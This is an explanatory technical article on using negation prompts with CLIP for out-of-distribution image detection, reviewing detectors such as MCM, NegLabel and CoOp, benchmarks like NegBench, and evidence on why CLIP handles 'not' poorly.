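# Negation prompts for out-of-distribution detection with CLIP

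## How does CLIP decide that an image is unfamiliar, and what would "not" add?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an image shows none of the classes a system was told about. An ordinary image classifier picks a class from a fixed list whatever the image contains, often with high confidence. A detector is meant to catch OOD images before the classifier labels them, so that the system can respond cautiously or pass the case to a person. Images that show a listed class are called in-distribution (ID).

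Much recent work on out-of-distribution detection builds on CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. A low match with every class name is a sign that the image belongs to none of the classes. Because CLIP accepts text, users can also describe what an image does not show, which they couldn't do with older classifiers. Such a description, for example "not a photo of a dog", is called a negation prompt.

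An image is unfamiliar here if it is out-of-distribution (OOD), which *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) defines relative to the system's class list rather than CLIP's training data. A tiger is therefore OOD for a system whose list doesn't include tigers, even if CLIP was trained on thousands of tiger images.

### How CLIP compares an image with text

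CLIP consists of two neural networks: an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector of the same length (512 numbers in the widely used ViT-B/16 version). These vectors are called embeddings, and the cosine of the angle between them measures how well the picture and the sentence match.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP's image and text encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. A batch of N pairs has N² possible image-text pairings, of which only N are real. The training objective raises the cosine of the N real pairs and lowers it for the other N² − N, which is why the method is called contrastive. The objective rewards a caption for scoring higher than the other captions in the batch,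 but it sets no absolute level at which a match counts as good. Ming and colleagues observe that CLIP's image-text cosines mostly fall between 0.1 and 0.3.

To classify an image, a user writes one text per class. Radford and colleagues recommend the template "A photo of a {label}.", since the texts in CLIP's training data were usually sentences and seldom single words; on the ImageNet benchmark the template alone added 1.3 points of accuracy over bare class names. If $s_i$ is the cosine between the image and the text for class $i$, a softmax over the $K$ classes turns the cosines into probabilities:

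$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the softmax exaggerates differences between the similarity scores. A small $\tau$ gives nearly all the probability to the best match, while a large one spreads it almost evenly. CLIP learns its temperature during training, starting from 0.07 with a minimum of 0.01. The probabilities always sum to one over the listed classes, so they do so even when the image belongs to none of them. Ming and colleagues give the example of a tree classified as a bird.

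### Two scores for rejecting an image

Ming and colleagues proposed the simplest CLIP detector, maximum concept matching (MCM), which takes the largest softmax probability as the score. An older alternative, MaxLogit, takes the largest raw similarity and skips the softmax:

$$S_{\text{MCM}} = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{MaxLogit}} = \max_i s_i$$

With either score, the detector accepts the image as ID if the score reaches a threshold $\lambda$ and rejects it otherwise.

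Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) introduced MaxLogit for conventional classifiers in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. They objected to softmax because long class lists contain many similar classes. If a photo shows an ordinary dog of uncertain breed, softmax splits the probability among several breeds, so the maximum is low and the image looks unfamiliar. The best class's raw score, which MaxLogit uses, does not depend on how many similar classes are on the list.

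For CLIP, Ming and colleagues argue the reverse. An OOD image tends to have similar cosines with all the class names, while an ID image has one that stands out, yet the highest cosine can be much the same in both cases. They therefore keep the softmax but set $\tau$ to 1, far above CLIP's own value. The cosines are so close together that the exponentials are almost linear, and the MCM score is roughly $\frac{1}{K}(1 + s_{\max} - \bar{s})$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average cosine over all classes. MCM thus ranks images by how far the highest cosine exceeds the average, while MaxLogit uses only the highest cosine. All MCM scores are just above $1/K$, so with 100 classes the threshold was about 0.011.

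### The usual test

Two metrics summarise a detector's performance. AUROC is the chance that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. FPR95 is the share of OOD images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better.

The standard ID set is ImageNet-1K, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, assembled the four OOD sets that most later papers use by hand-picking categories that ImageNet-1K lacks. The last column below comes from Ansari, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *NegRefine*. They checked SUN themselves and took the other three figures from an earlier manual inspection.

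| OOD set | Contents | Images | Share that does show an ImageNet-1K class |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 110 plant classes | 10,000 | 2.5% |
| SUN | 50 nature-related scene classes, such as forest and iceberg | 10,000 | 26.2% |
| Places | 50 scene classes | 10,000 | 59.5% |
| Textures | surface patterns, the whole dataset | 5,640 | 25.6% |

The contamination is serious because the test counts some correct decisions as errors, such as when a detector accepts a Places photograph after recognising an ImageNet object in it. Differences of a few points on Places, SUN or Textures are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

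On these four sets, with the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, Ming and colleagues report an average AUROC of 90.77% and an average FPR95 of 42.74% for MCM. This means that a threshold that keeps 95% of the in-distribution images also accepts about 43% of the out-of-distribution ones. Without the softmax, FPR95 rose to 69.08%. In *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) measured a much better 52.49% for MaxLogit, but they used a CLIP model with different training data and compared the result with the MCM figure copied from Ming and colleagues. MCM does better in both papers, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The CLIPN comparison also gives an FPR95 of 76.22% for the plain maximum softmax probability, which is MCM's formula, presumably at CLIP's own low temperature.

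MCM does worse on cleaner test sets. On NINCO, which was meant to be a more reliable OOD test set for ImageNet-1K, Ansari and colleagues found that MCM's AUROC fell to 74.34% and that it accepted 79.33% of the OOD images as in-distribution.

### A tiger among cows, cats and fish

Suppose a system has three known classes: cow, cat and fish. The similarities in this table are invented but within the range CLIP produces.

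| Image | "cow" | "cat" | "fish" | MaxLogit | MCM (τ = 1) | Softmax (τ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo of a cat | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.358 | 1.000 |
| Cat half hidden by a sofa | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.347 | 0.992 |
| Tiger | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.351 | 0.997 |
| Teapot | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.336 | 0.576 |

The teapot is easy to reject because it matches nothing well and ranks lowest on all three scores. The tiger resembles a cat far more than it resembles a cow or a fish, so the softmax gives it a high score and the detector accepts it. Moving the threshold does not help, because the tiger outscores the half-hidden cat in every column, so any threshold strict enough to reject the tiger also rejects the cat. Choosing between MCM and MaxLogit makes little difference here, since the tiger's best match is both high in itself and well above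 the average.

According to Wang and colleagues, hard OOD images generally lie close to one known class and far from all the others, as typical ID images do. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Negative Prompts* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to the features that classification relies on. For example, pointed ears are enough to tell a cat from a horse, but not from everything else.

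CLIP can separate some similar classes. Ming and colleagues tested MCM on ten ImageNet classes against twenty similar ones, with pairs such as dog and wolf, and it accepted only 5% of the images from the other twenty. But ten classes leave a lot of empty space between them. For a conventional classifier with the maximum softmax score, Huang and Li found that FPR95 rose from 17.34% to 76.94% as the number of ImageNet classes grew from 50 to 1,000.

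### What a denial could add

All the scores so far depend only on how well the image fits each class. Negation is meant to add a different kind of evidence. Once the detector has found that "cat" is the best match, it also compares the image with "not a photo of a cat". Nie and colleagues point out that this description is false for a cat and true for a tiger.

Suppose the tiger scored 0.29 with the negated prompt and 0.27 with the affirmative one, while the half-hidden cat scored 0.21 and 0.25. A rule that accepts an image only when the affirmative prompt scores higher would keep the cat and reject the tiger, which no threshold in the table could do. This comparison is useful only for the best-matching class, because a photograph of a cow is also not a photograph of a cat, even though cow is one of the listed classes.

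Negation prompts depend on the text encoder placing "not a photo of a cat" nearer to images of tigers than to images of cats. But Nie and colleagues found that unmodified CLIP matched the phrase to a photo of a cat better than to a photo of a tiger. Researchers have therefore trained either a second text encoder, as Wang and colleagues did for their detector, CLIPN, or new prompts for the original encoder.

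### Three meanings of "negative"

Papers on CLIP-based detection use the word "negative" for three different things, and only one of them is negation in the ordinary sense.

A negation prompt is a plain-language phrase that negates a class, such as "not a photo of a cat" or "a photo without a cat". Anyone can tell whether it is true of a picture.

A learned negative prompt is a set of vectors trained to serve as "not a cat". The vectors go into the text encoder in place of words, but they need not correspond to any words. Nie and colleagues use such prompts, and so do Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) in *Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

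A negative label is simply the name of some other thing. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, introduced a detector, NegLabel, that draws a vast number of these from text databases and has them compete with the known classes. Its score is the share of the softmax that goes to the known classes:

$$S_{\text{NegLabel}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\tilde{s}_j/\tau}}$$

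Here $\tilde{s}_j$ is the image's similarity to the $j$-th of $M$ negative labels, and $\tau$ is 0.01. If "tiger" is among the negative labels and the tiger photograph matches it at 0.31, the share left for cow, cat and fish drops to about 0.02 and the detector rejects the image. None of this uses the word "not", and CLIP only has to recognise a tiger, which is the sort of thing it was trained to do.

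The hard part is choosing the labels. NegLabel ranks the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a lexical database of English, and keeps the 15% least similar to the known classes. This may well discard "tiger" because it is close to "cat". A detector of this kind can also reject a legitimate image. Ansari and colleagues show this with an ImageNet photograph of a daisy that matches "daisy" at 0.319 and the negative label "blue-eyed african daisy" at 0.348.

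Terminology varies between papers. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) calls the same rival names "negative texts". Some methods also fit more than one category. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a detector, LAPT, that starts its prompts from negative labels and then tunes them by training.

### Class names only, or a few labelled images

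A zero-shot detector receives the names of the ID classes but no images of them. By this definition, MCM, NegLabel and CLIPN are all zero-shot, although CLIPN needs additional training on general image-caption data. A few-shot detector also receives some labelled ID images, such as the 16 per class that Li and colleagues use. *TINS* (2026) blurs this distinction by using the negative-label approach but choosing the labels with the help of sample images from each ID class.

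Few-shot detectors usually put their images to work through prompt learning, which Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, brought to CLIP with a method named CoOp. Wording matters to CLIP more than one would like; on one dataset, adding "a" before the class name raised accuracy by over five points. CoOp stops searching for good wording and replaces "a photo of a" with trainable vectors:

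$$t_i = [V]_1 [V]_2 \ldots [V]_M [\text{CLASS}_i]$$

Each $[V]$ has the same dimension as CLIP's word embeddings, and $M$ is typically 4 or 16. Training keeps both encoders frozen and updates only the vectors, by backpropagating the classification error on the labelled images through the text encoder. The classes may share one set of vectors, or each class may have its own. With 16 images per class, CoOp beat hand-written prompts by about 15 points of accuracy on average over 11 datasets, though by less than 5 on ImageNet.

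Prompt learning improves OOD detection even without negative prompts. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Nie and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 32.58% for zero-shot MCM and 13.58% for CoOp, which learns only affirmative prompts. A few-shot detector with negative prompts therefore has to beat CoOp, not just MCM, before any improvement can be attributed to those prompts.

The learned vectors are also hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues looked up the vocabulary entries nearest to each one. For a dataset of pet photographs, these included "fluffy" and "paw", but together the entries made no sense, and the nearest word may not reflect what a vector does. Learned negative prompts have the same problem. They are called negative because of what their designers trained them to do, and nobody can tell by reading one whether it expresses negation.

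## What does unmodified CLIP do with "not a photo of a dog"?

Adding "not" to a prompt changes CLIP's match score, sometimes by enough to change which of two prompts scores higher. But the change depends only weakly on whether the negated prompt is true of the picture, and a detector needs that dependence to be strong.

### Adding "not" to a prompt

Nie and colleagues gave CLIP one image and two prompts at a time and recorded how it divided the probability between the prompts. They then added "not" to one or both prompts and repeated the test. The table shortens "a photo of a dog" to "dog" and "not a photo of a dog" to "not dog".

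| Image | Plain prompts | With "not" added |
|---|---|---|
| Elephant | elephant 1.00, dog 0.00 | not elephant 1.00, not dog 0.00 |
| Cat | cat 1.00, elephant 0.00 | not cat 0.99, not elephant 0.01 |
| House | house 1.00, car 0.00 | not house 0.99, not car 0.01 |
| Girl | girl 0.99, dog 0.01 | not girl 0.94, not dog 0.06 |
| Neither dog nor cat | dog 0.71, cat 0.29 | dog 0.34, not cat 0.66 |
| Neither dog nor cat | dog 0.69, cat 0.31 | dog 0.24, not cat 0.76 |
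| Neither dog nor elephant | dog 0.98, elephant 0.02 | dog 0.44, not elephant 0.56 |
| Neither car nor plane | car 0.81, plane 0.19 | car 0.38, not plane 0.62 |

In the first four rows, one of the prompts names what the picture shows. Putting "not" in front of both prompts hardly changes the result. It should reverse it, because for a picture of an elephant, "not a photo of a dog" is true and "not a photo of an elephant" is false.

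In the last four rows, neither prompt names what the picture shows, and adding "not" to the weaker prompt makes it score higher than the other. This happens to be correct, since a picture without a cat is not a photo of a cat. The results for the elephant and the house make it hard to believe that CLIP understands "not", though these four rows alone would suggest it does. A simpler explanation, which fits all eight rows, is that CLIP matches the noun and "not" adds a little to the score whether or not the prompt is true. If the probabilities come from a softmax at CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, "not" raised the cosine by 0.016 to 0.041 in the last four rows. That is enough to change which prompt wins when both nouns fit the picture badly, but too little to outweigh a noun that fits it well.

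Nie and colleagues also ran a larger count on the four usual OOD sets. For each image and each ImageNet-1K class name, CLIP had to choose between "a photo of a [class]" and "not a photo of a [class]", and it mostly chose the negated prompt. That choice is nearly always correct for these images, because even a Places photograph that contains an ImageNet object contains only a few of the 1,000 classes. A model that understood "not" would produce this result, but so would a model that scored every prompt containing the word higher. Distinguishing between the two would require in-distribution images, which the count did not include.

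### A statement against its own negation

Two other tests include the missing kind of image. In *Know "No" Better*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) used CelebA, a set of face photographs labelled for 40 attributes. For each attribute they wrote one prompt that affirms it and one that denies it, such as "a photo of a person not wearing glasses", and CLIP had to pick the true one. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on faces with the attribute and on faces without it. A model that always picked the negated prompt would score 50%. CLIP's ViT-L/14 version scored 60.8%, which is close to guessing, though some of the errors may come from failing to recognise the attribute rather than from the negation.

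In *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024) tested CLIP on simpler sentences from the VALSE benchmark. Each of 505 images comes with a pair of sentences such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes", and the negated sentence is true for about half the images. CLIP picked the true sentence for 69% of the images. The researchers also sorted 490 of the pairs by the gap between their two scores, and counted a pair as ambiguous if the gap was at most 1 on CLIP's scaled similarity (about 0.01 in cosine).

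| Image | Clearly right | Ambiguous | Clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the thing named | 81 | 145 | 14 |
| Does not show it | 72 | 150 | 28 |

Three-fifths of the pairs were near ties. Among the rest, CLIP was right 85% of the time when the object was in the image and 72% of the time when it was not. Accuracy also depended on the object's size, reaching 85% when the object was present and filled at least a tenth of the image.

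This is the best evidence that unmodified CLIP gets some information from negation, and it shows that "no" doesn't simply add a fixed amount to the score. But the signal is weak, and it doesn't improve with model size. Park and colleagues ran four versions of CLIP on the same VALSE task and got 71% from the smallest and 65% from the largest, an L/14 that takes higher-resolution images.

They also built NegRefCOCOg, which tests the other direction by giving CLIP one negated description and two image crops showing the same kind of object. For example, CLIP might have to match a description of a man *not* riding an elephant to one of two crops showing different men. The four versions of CLIP chose the right crop 57% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

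### How NegBench works

The largest test of this kind is NegBench, which Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*. It has about 79,000 examples in 18 task variations, covering photographs, video, chest X-rays and synthetic images.

| Source | Contents | Retrieval examples | Multiple-choice or two-choice examples |
|---|---|---|---|
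| COCO | everyday photographs, 80 object types | 10,000 | 11,828 |
| VOC2007 | everyday photographs, 20 object types | none | 10,064 |
| MSR-VTT | short videos | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| CheXpert | chest X-rays | none | 3,657 |
| HardNeg-Syn | synthetic images | 20,000 | 20,000 |

Writing a negated caption requires knowing what is missing from the picture, and the missing thing should be plausible there. For example, "There is no giraffe" tests little when the picture shows a kitchen. For COCO and VOC2007, which list the objects in each image, Alhamoud and colleagues counted which objects tend to appear together and chose an absent object that usually accompanies those present. For the videos, they used the language model LLaMA 3.1 to propose present and absent things from the existing captions. Where a dataset had no object labels, they checked the proposals with an object detector.

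LLaMA 3.1 paraphrased the template captions into more natural English. Every task has both a template version and a paraphrased version, except the X-ray tasks, which use only templates.

The synthetic set is more tightly controlled. The image generator Stable Diffusion produced pairs of scenes that differ in one object, such as an armadillo with a cactus and an armadillo without one. A detector then confirmed that the object was present in one image and absent from the other.

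### Finding an image from a negated caption

In the retrieval task, the model receives an ordinary caption with an added denial, such as "There is no fork in the image," and ranks a collection of images. The measure is recall@5, the share of captions for which the intended image is among the top five.

OpenAI's CLIP (the ViT-B/32 version) had a recall of 54.8% with the original COCO captions and 48.0% with the negated ones. Recall fell by 7.7 points for a version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M and by 7.6 points for one trained on DataComp. On the videos, recall for OpenAI's CLIP fell from 50.6% to 45.8%. The declines were larger on the synthetic images, where each scene has a nearly identical version that contains the unwanted object.

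The COCO test is lenient, so the seven-point fall may understate how poorly CLIP handles negation. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Know-Thy-Not*, point out that few of the 5,000 COCO images contain both the wanted object and the unwanted one, so a model can ignore the negation and still find the right image from the rest of the caption. The test can also be too strict. It labels only one image as correct, so some retrieved images that satisfy the negated query count as wrong, as *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) illustrates.

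Kim and colleagues built a stricter collection, COCO-Confusion, in which every image contains the wanted object and some also contain the unwanted one. They tried the query "a car is present but no traffic light" on SigLIP 2, a newer image-text encoder from Google. With the largest version they tested, the top five images all contained a traffic light.

### Multiple choice, and a score of 3%

The multiple-choice task gives the model an image and four captions, of which one is true. The true caption takes one of three forms:

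- affirmation, such as "This image includes A";
- negation, such as "This image does not include B";
- a hybrid, such as "This image includes A but not B".

The false captions affirm something absent, deny something present, or do both. Random guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's original CLIP scored 39% on COCO, the best result among the CLIP models that Alhamoud and colleagues tested.

That average combines very different results. On VOC2007, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the true caption was an affirmation and 3% of the time when it was a negation. *HANCLIP* (Le, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) reran NegBench on three sizes of OpenAI's CLIP and found the same pattern.

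| Version of CLIP | True caption affirms | True caption negates | True caption is a hybrid | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 69.2% | 6.9% | 39.5% | 39.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 73.0% | 10.5% | 39.4% | 41.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | 62.4% | 7.7% | 41.6% | 38.0% |

The NegBench paper gives two scores for OpenAI's CLIP on COCO, 39.2% in the main text and 16.27% in an appendix, without explaining the difference. *What "Not" to Detect* (2025) uses the lower figure. Le and colleagues measured 39.4% when they repeated the test, which supports the higher one.

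A score of 3% is much worse than ignorance. A model that knew nothing about the pictures, or couldn't read, would be right about a quarter of the time. To be wrong 97% of the time, a model has to recognise what is in the picture and use that knowledge in the wrong way. One of the VOC2007 questions shows how. The image contains a motorbike and no person, and these are the options:

| Caption | True? | Things it names |
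|---|---|---|
| There is no person in this image. | Yes | person |
| This image shows a person, but no motorbike is included. | No | person, motorbike |
| A person is present in this image. | No | person |
| This image does not feature a motorbike. | No | motorbike |

A model that matches only nouns would rank the last caption highest because it mentions only the motorbike, even though it wrongly describes the motorbike as absent. The true caption would at best tie for last, because the only noun it mentions is a person, and there is no person in the picture. Such a model would make this error more reliably as it got better at recognising motorbikes.

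Alhamoud and colleagues call this tendency affirmation bias. The model matches a text by the things it names and disregards the words that deny them. The name can mislead, because the bias doesn't make a model favour affirmative captions. Most of the CLIP models chose negated captions too often. In two-thirds of the questions no purely affirmative caption is true, so a caption that names only visible things must wrongly say that something visible is absent. A model that disregards "no" will pick that caption. The small bonus for "not" in the tests by Nie and colleagues would also favour negated captions, though NegBench doesn't measure it separately.

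The design of the questions therefore heavily penalizes affirmation bias, so the 3% doesn't show how often CLIP mishandles negation in general. CLIP scored 69% on VALSE because both sentences name the same thing, so even a slight effect of "no" can decide the answer. In NegBench, the options name different things, and the nouns outweigh that effect.

### Chest X-rays

NegBench also includes a medical test with a task close to OOD detection. In the control version, the model chooses between two conditions, such as "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image shows Atelectasis" (a collapsed lung or part of one). In the negation version, it chooses between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image does not show Lung Opacity". Both versions also have four-choice forms.

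Alhamoud and colleagues tested two models trained on biomedical images and text. Introducing negation lowered the accuracy of BioMedCLIP by 15.8 points and that of CONCH by 33.2. These models might be expected to handle negation better than CLIP, because medical reports often record that a condition is absent. CONCH is a weaker test of this, because its developers built it for pathology, which works with tissue samples rather than X-rays. The control and negation versions also test different tasks. In the control version, the model has to tell two conditions apart, while in the negation version it has to judge whether one condition is present. Both models did worse on the negation version, even though its task looks simpler.

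### Larger and newer models

Alhamoud and colleagues found that scaling CLIP from 86 million parameters to 307 million and 632 million did not improve its performance on the multiple-choice task. Two newer designs, SigLIP and AIMV2, also did no better than the original CLIP on this task, though they do better on many others.

Kim and colleagues added nine models to the comparison, including three sizes of SigLIP 2. Their CLIP models were trained on LAION-2B, a public dataset, which is why the smallest scores 24.4% on COCO rather than the 39% of OpenAI's CLIP. The last column gives recall@5 with ordinary COCO captions, as a measure of general ability.

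| Model | COCO multiple choice | VOC2007 multiple choice | Ordinary COCO retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 24.4% | 27.2% | 65.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 25.4% | 25.3% | 70.8% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 30.2% | 31.9% | 73.2% |
| EVA-02 ViT-B/16 | 30.2% | 27.8% | 66.6% |
| EVA-02 ViT-L/14 | 31.5% | 31.9% | 70.9% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 28.8% | 31.1% | 72.3% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32 | 27.1% | 27.3% | 73.2% |
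| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 | 25.2% | 24.1% | 77.1% |
| SigLIP 2 So400m | 23.9% | 23.8% | 78.0% |

SigLIP 2 is the clearest example of size not helping with negation. As the model grows, ordinary retrieval improves by almost five points, but multiple-choice scores fall from just above chance to just below it. Size sometimes helps, since the largest CLIP scores about five points higher than the smaller ones, but its score is still far too low to be useful.

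A model with strong affirmation bias could average near 25%, the same as random choice, by doing well when the true caption is an affirmation and very badly when it is a negation. Kim and colleagues don't separate the questions by the form of the true caption, so their averages don't show that these models choose at random. The search for a car without a traffic light suggests that SigLIP 2 has the same bias as CLIP.

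### A detector that rejects when "not a dog" wins

The simplest detector based on negation uses the rule from the tiger example, which compares the affirmative and negation prompts for the best-matching class $c$. If $s_c$ and $s_{\neg c}$ are their cosines with the image, the detector rejects the image when

$$\delta = s_{\neg c} - s_c > 0$$

If CLIP ignored "not", $\delta$ would always be zero and the rule would never reject anything. If "not" adds a small bonus, as it seems to in the tests by Nie and colleagues, the rule rejects everything. The table below uses the earlier example of a system whose classes are cow, cat and fish. The "cat" scores are the invented ones from that example, and each "not cat" score is 0.02 higher.

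| Image | "cat" | "not cat" | Decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo of a cat | 0.30 | 0.32 | reject | accept |
| Cat half hidden by a sofa | 0.25 | 0.27 | reject | accept |
| Tiger | 0.27 | 0.29 | reject | reject |
| Teapot | 0.18 | 0.20 | reject | reject |

The detector catches every OOD image, but it also wrongly rejects every cat. Counting detections only on OOD sets, such as tigers and teapots, would miss this error and make the detector look perfect.

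An obvious fix is to reject an image only when $\delta$ exceeds a threshold $t$, chosen so that most cats pass. This removes a constant bonus, but then the detector depends entirely on how $\delta$ varies from image to image. In the table, $\delta$ is the same for every image, so no threshold can separate the tiger from the cats. In reality it varies somewhat, as VALSE shows, though it may not vary enough.

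The accuracies above allow a rough estimate of FPR95. A detector with the 60.8% balanced accuracy that Park and colleagues measured on faces, set to accept 95% of ID images, would reject only about 27% of OOD images, for an FPR95 of about 73%. With the 69% accuracy from VALSE, the FPR95 would be about 58%. MCM, which uses no negation, averages 42.74% on the usual four OOD sets. These figures are only a guide, because the images and prompts are different and balanced accuracy would change with the threshold, but they suggest that the comparison would be a poor detector by itself. A slight change of wording could also reverse many decisions, since three-fifths of the VALSE pairs differed by 0.01 or less in cosine similarity.

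Dropping the comparison and rejecting any image that strongly matches "not a photo of a cat" is worse. Unmodified CLIP matches that prompt better to a cat than to a tiger, so as the detector became stricter, it would reject the clearest cats first. The clear photo of a cat has the highest "not cat" score in the table.

A third option is to compare the negation prompts for all the classes and pick the class whose prompt scores lowest. For an image of an elephant, that prompt should be "not a photo of an elephant". Nie and colleagues found instead that it took nearly all the probability when compared with "not a photo of a dog", just as "a photo of an elephant" did when compared with "a photo of a dog". If that holds generally, the negation prompts rank the classes in the same order as the affirmative prompts and give the detector no new evidence.

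## Why do "a dog" and "no dog" get nearly the same match scores?

Adding "no" to a prompt barely changes the order in which CLIP ranks images. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) ranked the COCO validation photographs by their match with "a dog" and again by their match with "no dog", and did the same for other objects. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.94, where 1 means the same order. With "a dog", a photograph containing a dog outscored one without a dog 88% of the time, so CLIP was good at recognising the objects. With "no dog", the photograph without a dog should score higher, but it did only 11% of the time, close to the roughly 12% expected if the model ignored the word "no".

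Researchers have offered three explanations. CLIP's training may do little to reward learning negation. The text encoder may lose the negation, or record it in a form that image matching can't use. Or the geometry of cosine similarity may make correct negation impossible, in which case no amount of training could produce a reliable negation prompt for OOD detection.

### Training rewards matching the nouns

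Captions mostly describe what a picture shows. Park and colleagues searched the 414 million captions of LAION-400M, a public dataset used to train several open versions of CLIP, and found a negation word in 2.91 million of them, or 0.70%. Negation words made up 0.08% of all words. OpenAI has not released the data it used to train the original CLIP, so the share there is unknown.

A model can't learn about negation from some of these captions, because the negated words don't describe the picture. One example from Park and colleagues is a recipe for ribs with the promise "You will NOT fail with this technique". Another explains how to change a car battery "WITHOUT losing settings". Neither photograph could show what its caption negates. Park and colleagues give examples but no count, so nobody knows how many of the 2.91 million captions contain a negation that describes the picture.

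The rarity of negation words is only part of the problem. At a rate of 0.70%, about 230 captions in a batch of 32,768 contain one. But *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* points out that a batch almost never contains both a caption such as "a dog on the grass" and its negation, "a dog not on the grass". Without such a pair, the model can find the right caption for nearly every image from the nouns alone.

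By a rough calculation, ignoring "not" raises the model's loss very little. Suppose a batch does contain that pair, and the model gives both captions the same score. For each of the two dog photographs, it then splits the probability evenly between two captions, which adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss for that photograph. Averaged over 32,768 images, this raises the loss for choosing captions by about 0.00004. The loss for choosing images may rise more, since the model may prefer the wrong dog photograph for the negated caption, but averaging over the batch again keeps the increase small.

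The training objective can even penalise correct negation. It treats every caption as a mismatch for every other image in the batch, but "an image without a turtle" is true of almost all of them. Such a caption is a fair training example only if all the other images contain a turtle. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem when they made training data for *Is CLIP ideal?*, so they wrote captions of the form "A but not B" instead. Adding more negated captions would therefore not be enough. The captions would also have to appear in batches where the negation determines which image matches.

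Researchers call this behaviour bag-of-words matching, because the model treats a sentence as an unordered collection of the things it mentions. Alshehri and colleagues found the same behaviour with other logical words. Changing "and" to "or" in a query altered the image ranking about as little as a trivial rephrasing did (correlations with the original ranking of 0.94 and 0.95), while changing one of the nouns reordered the images substantially. A query's score was close to the average of the scores for its two nouns, even for "neither A nor B", which should score lowest when the image contains both.

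Alshehri and colleagues ran their "no dog" test on five fine-tuned versions of CLIP, most of them trained specifically on negation. These scored between 9% and 19%, compared with 11% for the original. If the original captions were the whole problem, fine-tuning on better ones should have fixed it. This evidence isn't conclusive, because fine-tuning starts from a model that already matches by nouns. Training from scratch on the improved captions might work better.

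### Following "no" through the text encoder

If the text encoder discarded "no" before producing the final embedding, no later step could use it. Quantmeyer and colleagues checked whether this happens by using causal tracing, which means copying part of a model's internal state from one run into another to see what changes.

CLIP's text encoder splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adds markers at the start and end. It processes them in 12 layers and keeps one vector per token at each layer. The sentence's embedding comes from the vector at the end marker. Quantmeyer and colleagues used the VALSE sentence pairs, adding "some" where necessary so that "There are some giraffes" and "There are no giraffes" had the same number of tokens. They ran the negated sentence and stored all its vectors. Then they ran the plain sentence many times, each time replacing one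 vector with its counterpart from the negated sentence, and measured how far the match score moved:

$$\text{effect}(l,p) = \frac{S_{\text{plain}} - S^{*}_{\text{plain}}(l,p)}{S_{\text{plain}} - S_{\text{negated}}}$$

Here $S^{*}_{\text{plain}}(l,p)$ is the plain sentence's score after the replacement at layer $l$ and position $p$. An effect of 1 means this single vector accounts for the whole difference between the sentences' scores, and 0 means it accounts for none of it.

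| Layers | Where replacing a vector has an effect |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | almost only at "no" |
| 4 to 7 | mainly at the full stop and the end marker, with no position restoring more than 60% |
| 8 to 12 | mostly at the end marker |

The handover happens at layer 4, which also contains the attention head that responds most selectively to "no". Attention heads move information between positions, and this one carries the information to the full stop. Only 8% of the heads showed much of this selectivity.

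The table covers sentence pairs that CLIP scored correctly by a clear margin, and in those cases negation evidently reaches the embedding. Tracing is much less informative about the failures because its formula divides by a score difference that is often close to zero. The attention heads responded to "no" in the same way whether CLIP's answer was right or wrong, and each head's selectivity correlated at most weakly with the result. This is some indirect evidence that the encoder passes "no" along even when the match fails, though Quantmeyer and colleagues say that their method cannot explain why it fails. Sentence length may contribute a little, since longer sentences had more similar plain and negated embeddings, and greater similarity tended to go with worse scores.

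### Recognising a negated sentence is easy

*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* seems to provide stronger evidence that CLIP encodes negation. The researchers had a language model write a negated version of each of 4,000 COCO captions, with varied wording. They trained a linear classifier to tell plain captions from negated ones using the vector at the end marker. At layer 4, the classifier was right at least 99% of the time on new captions for all three sizes of CLIP they tried. Its accuracy was highest in the middle layers.

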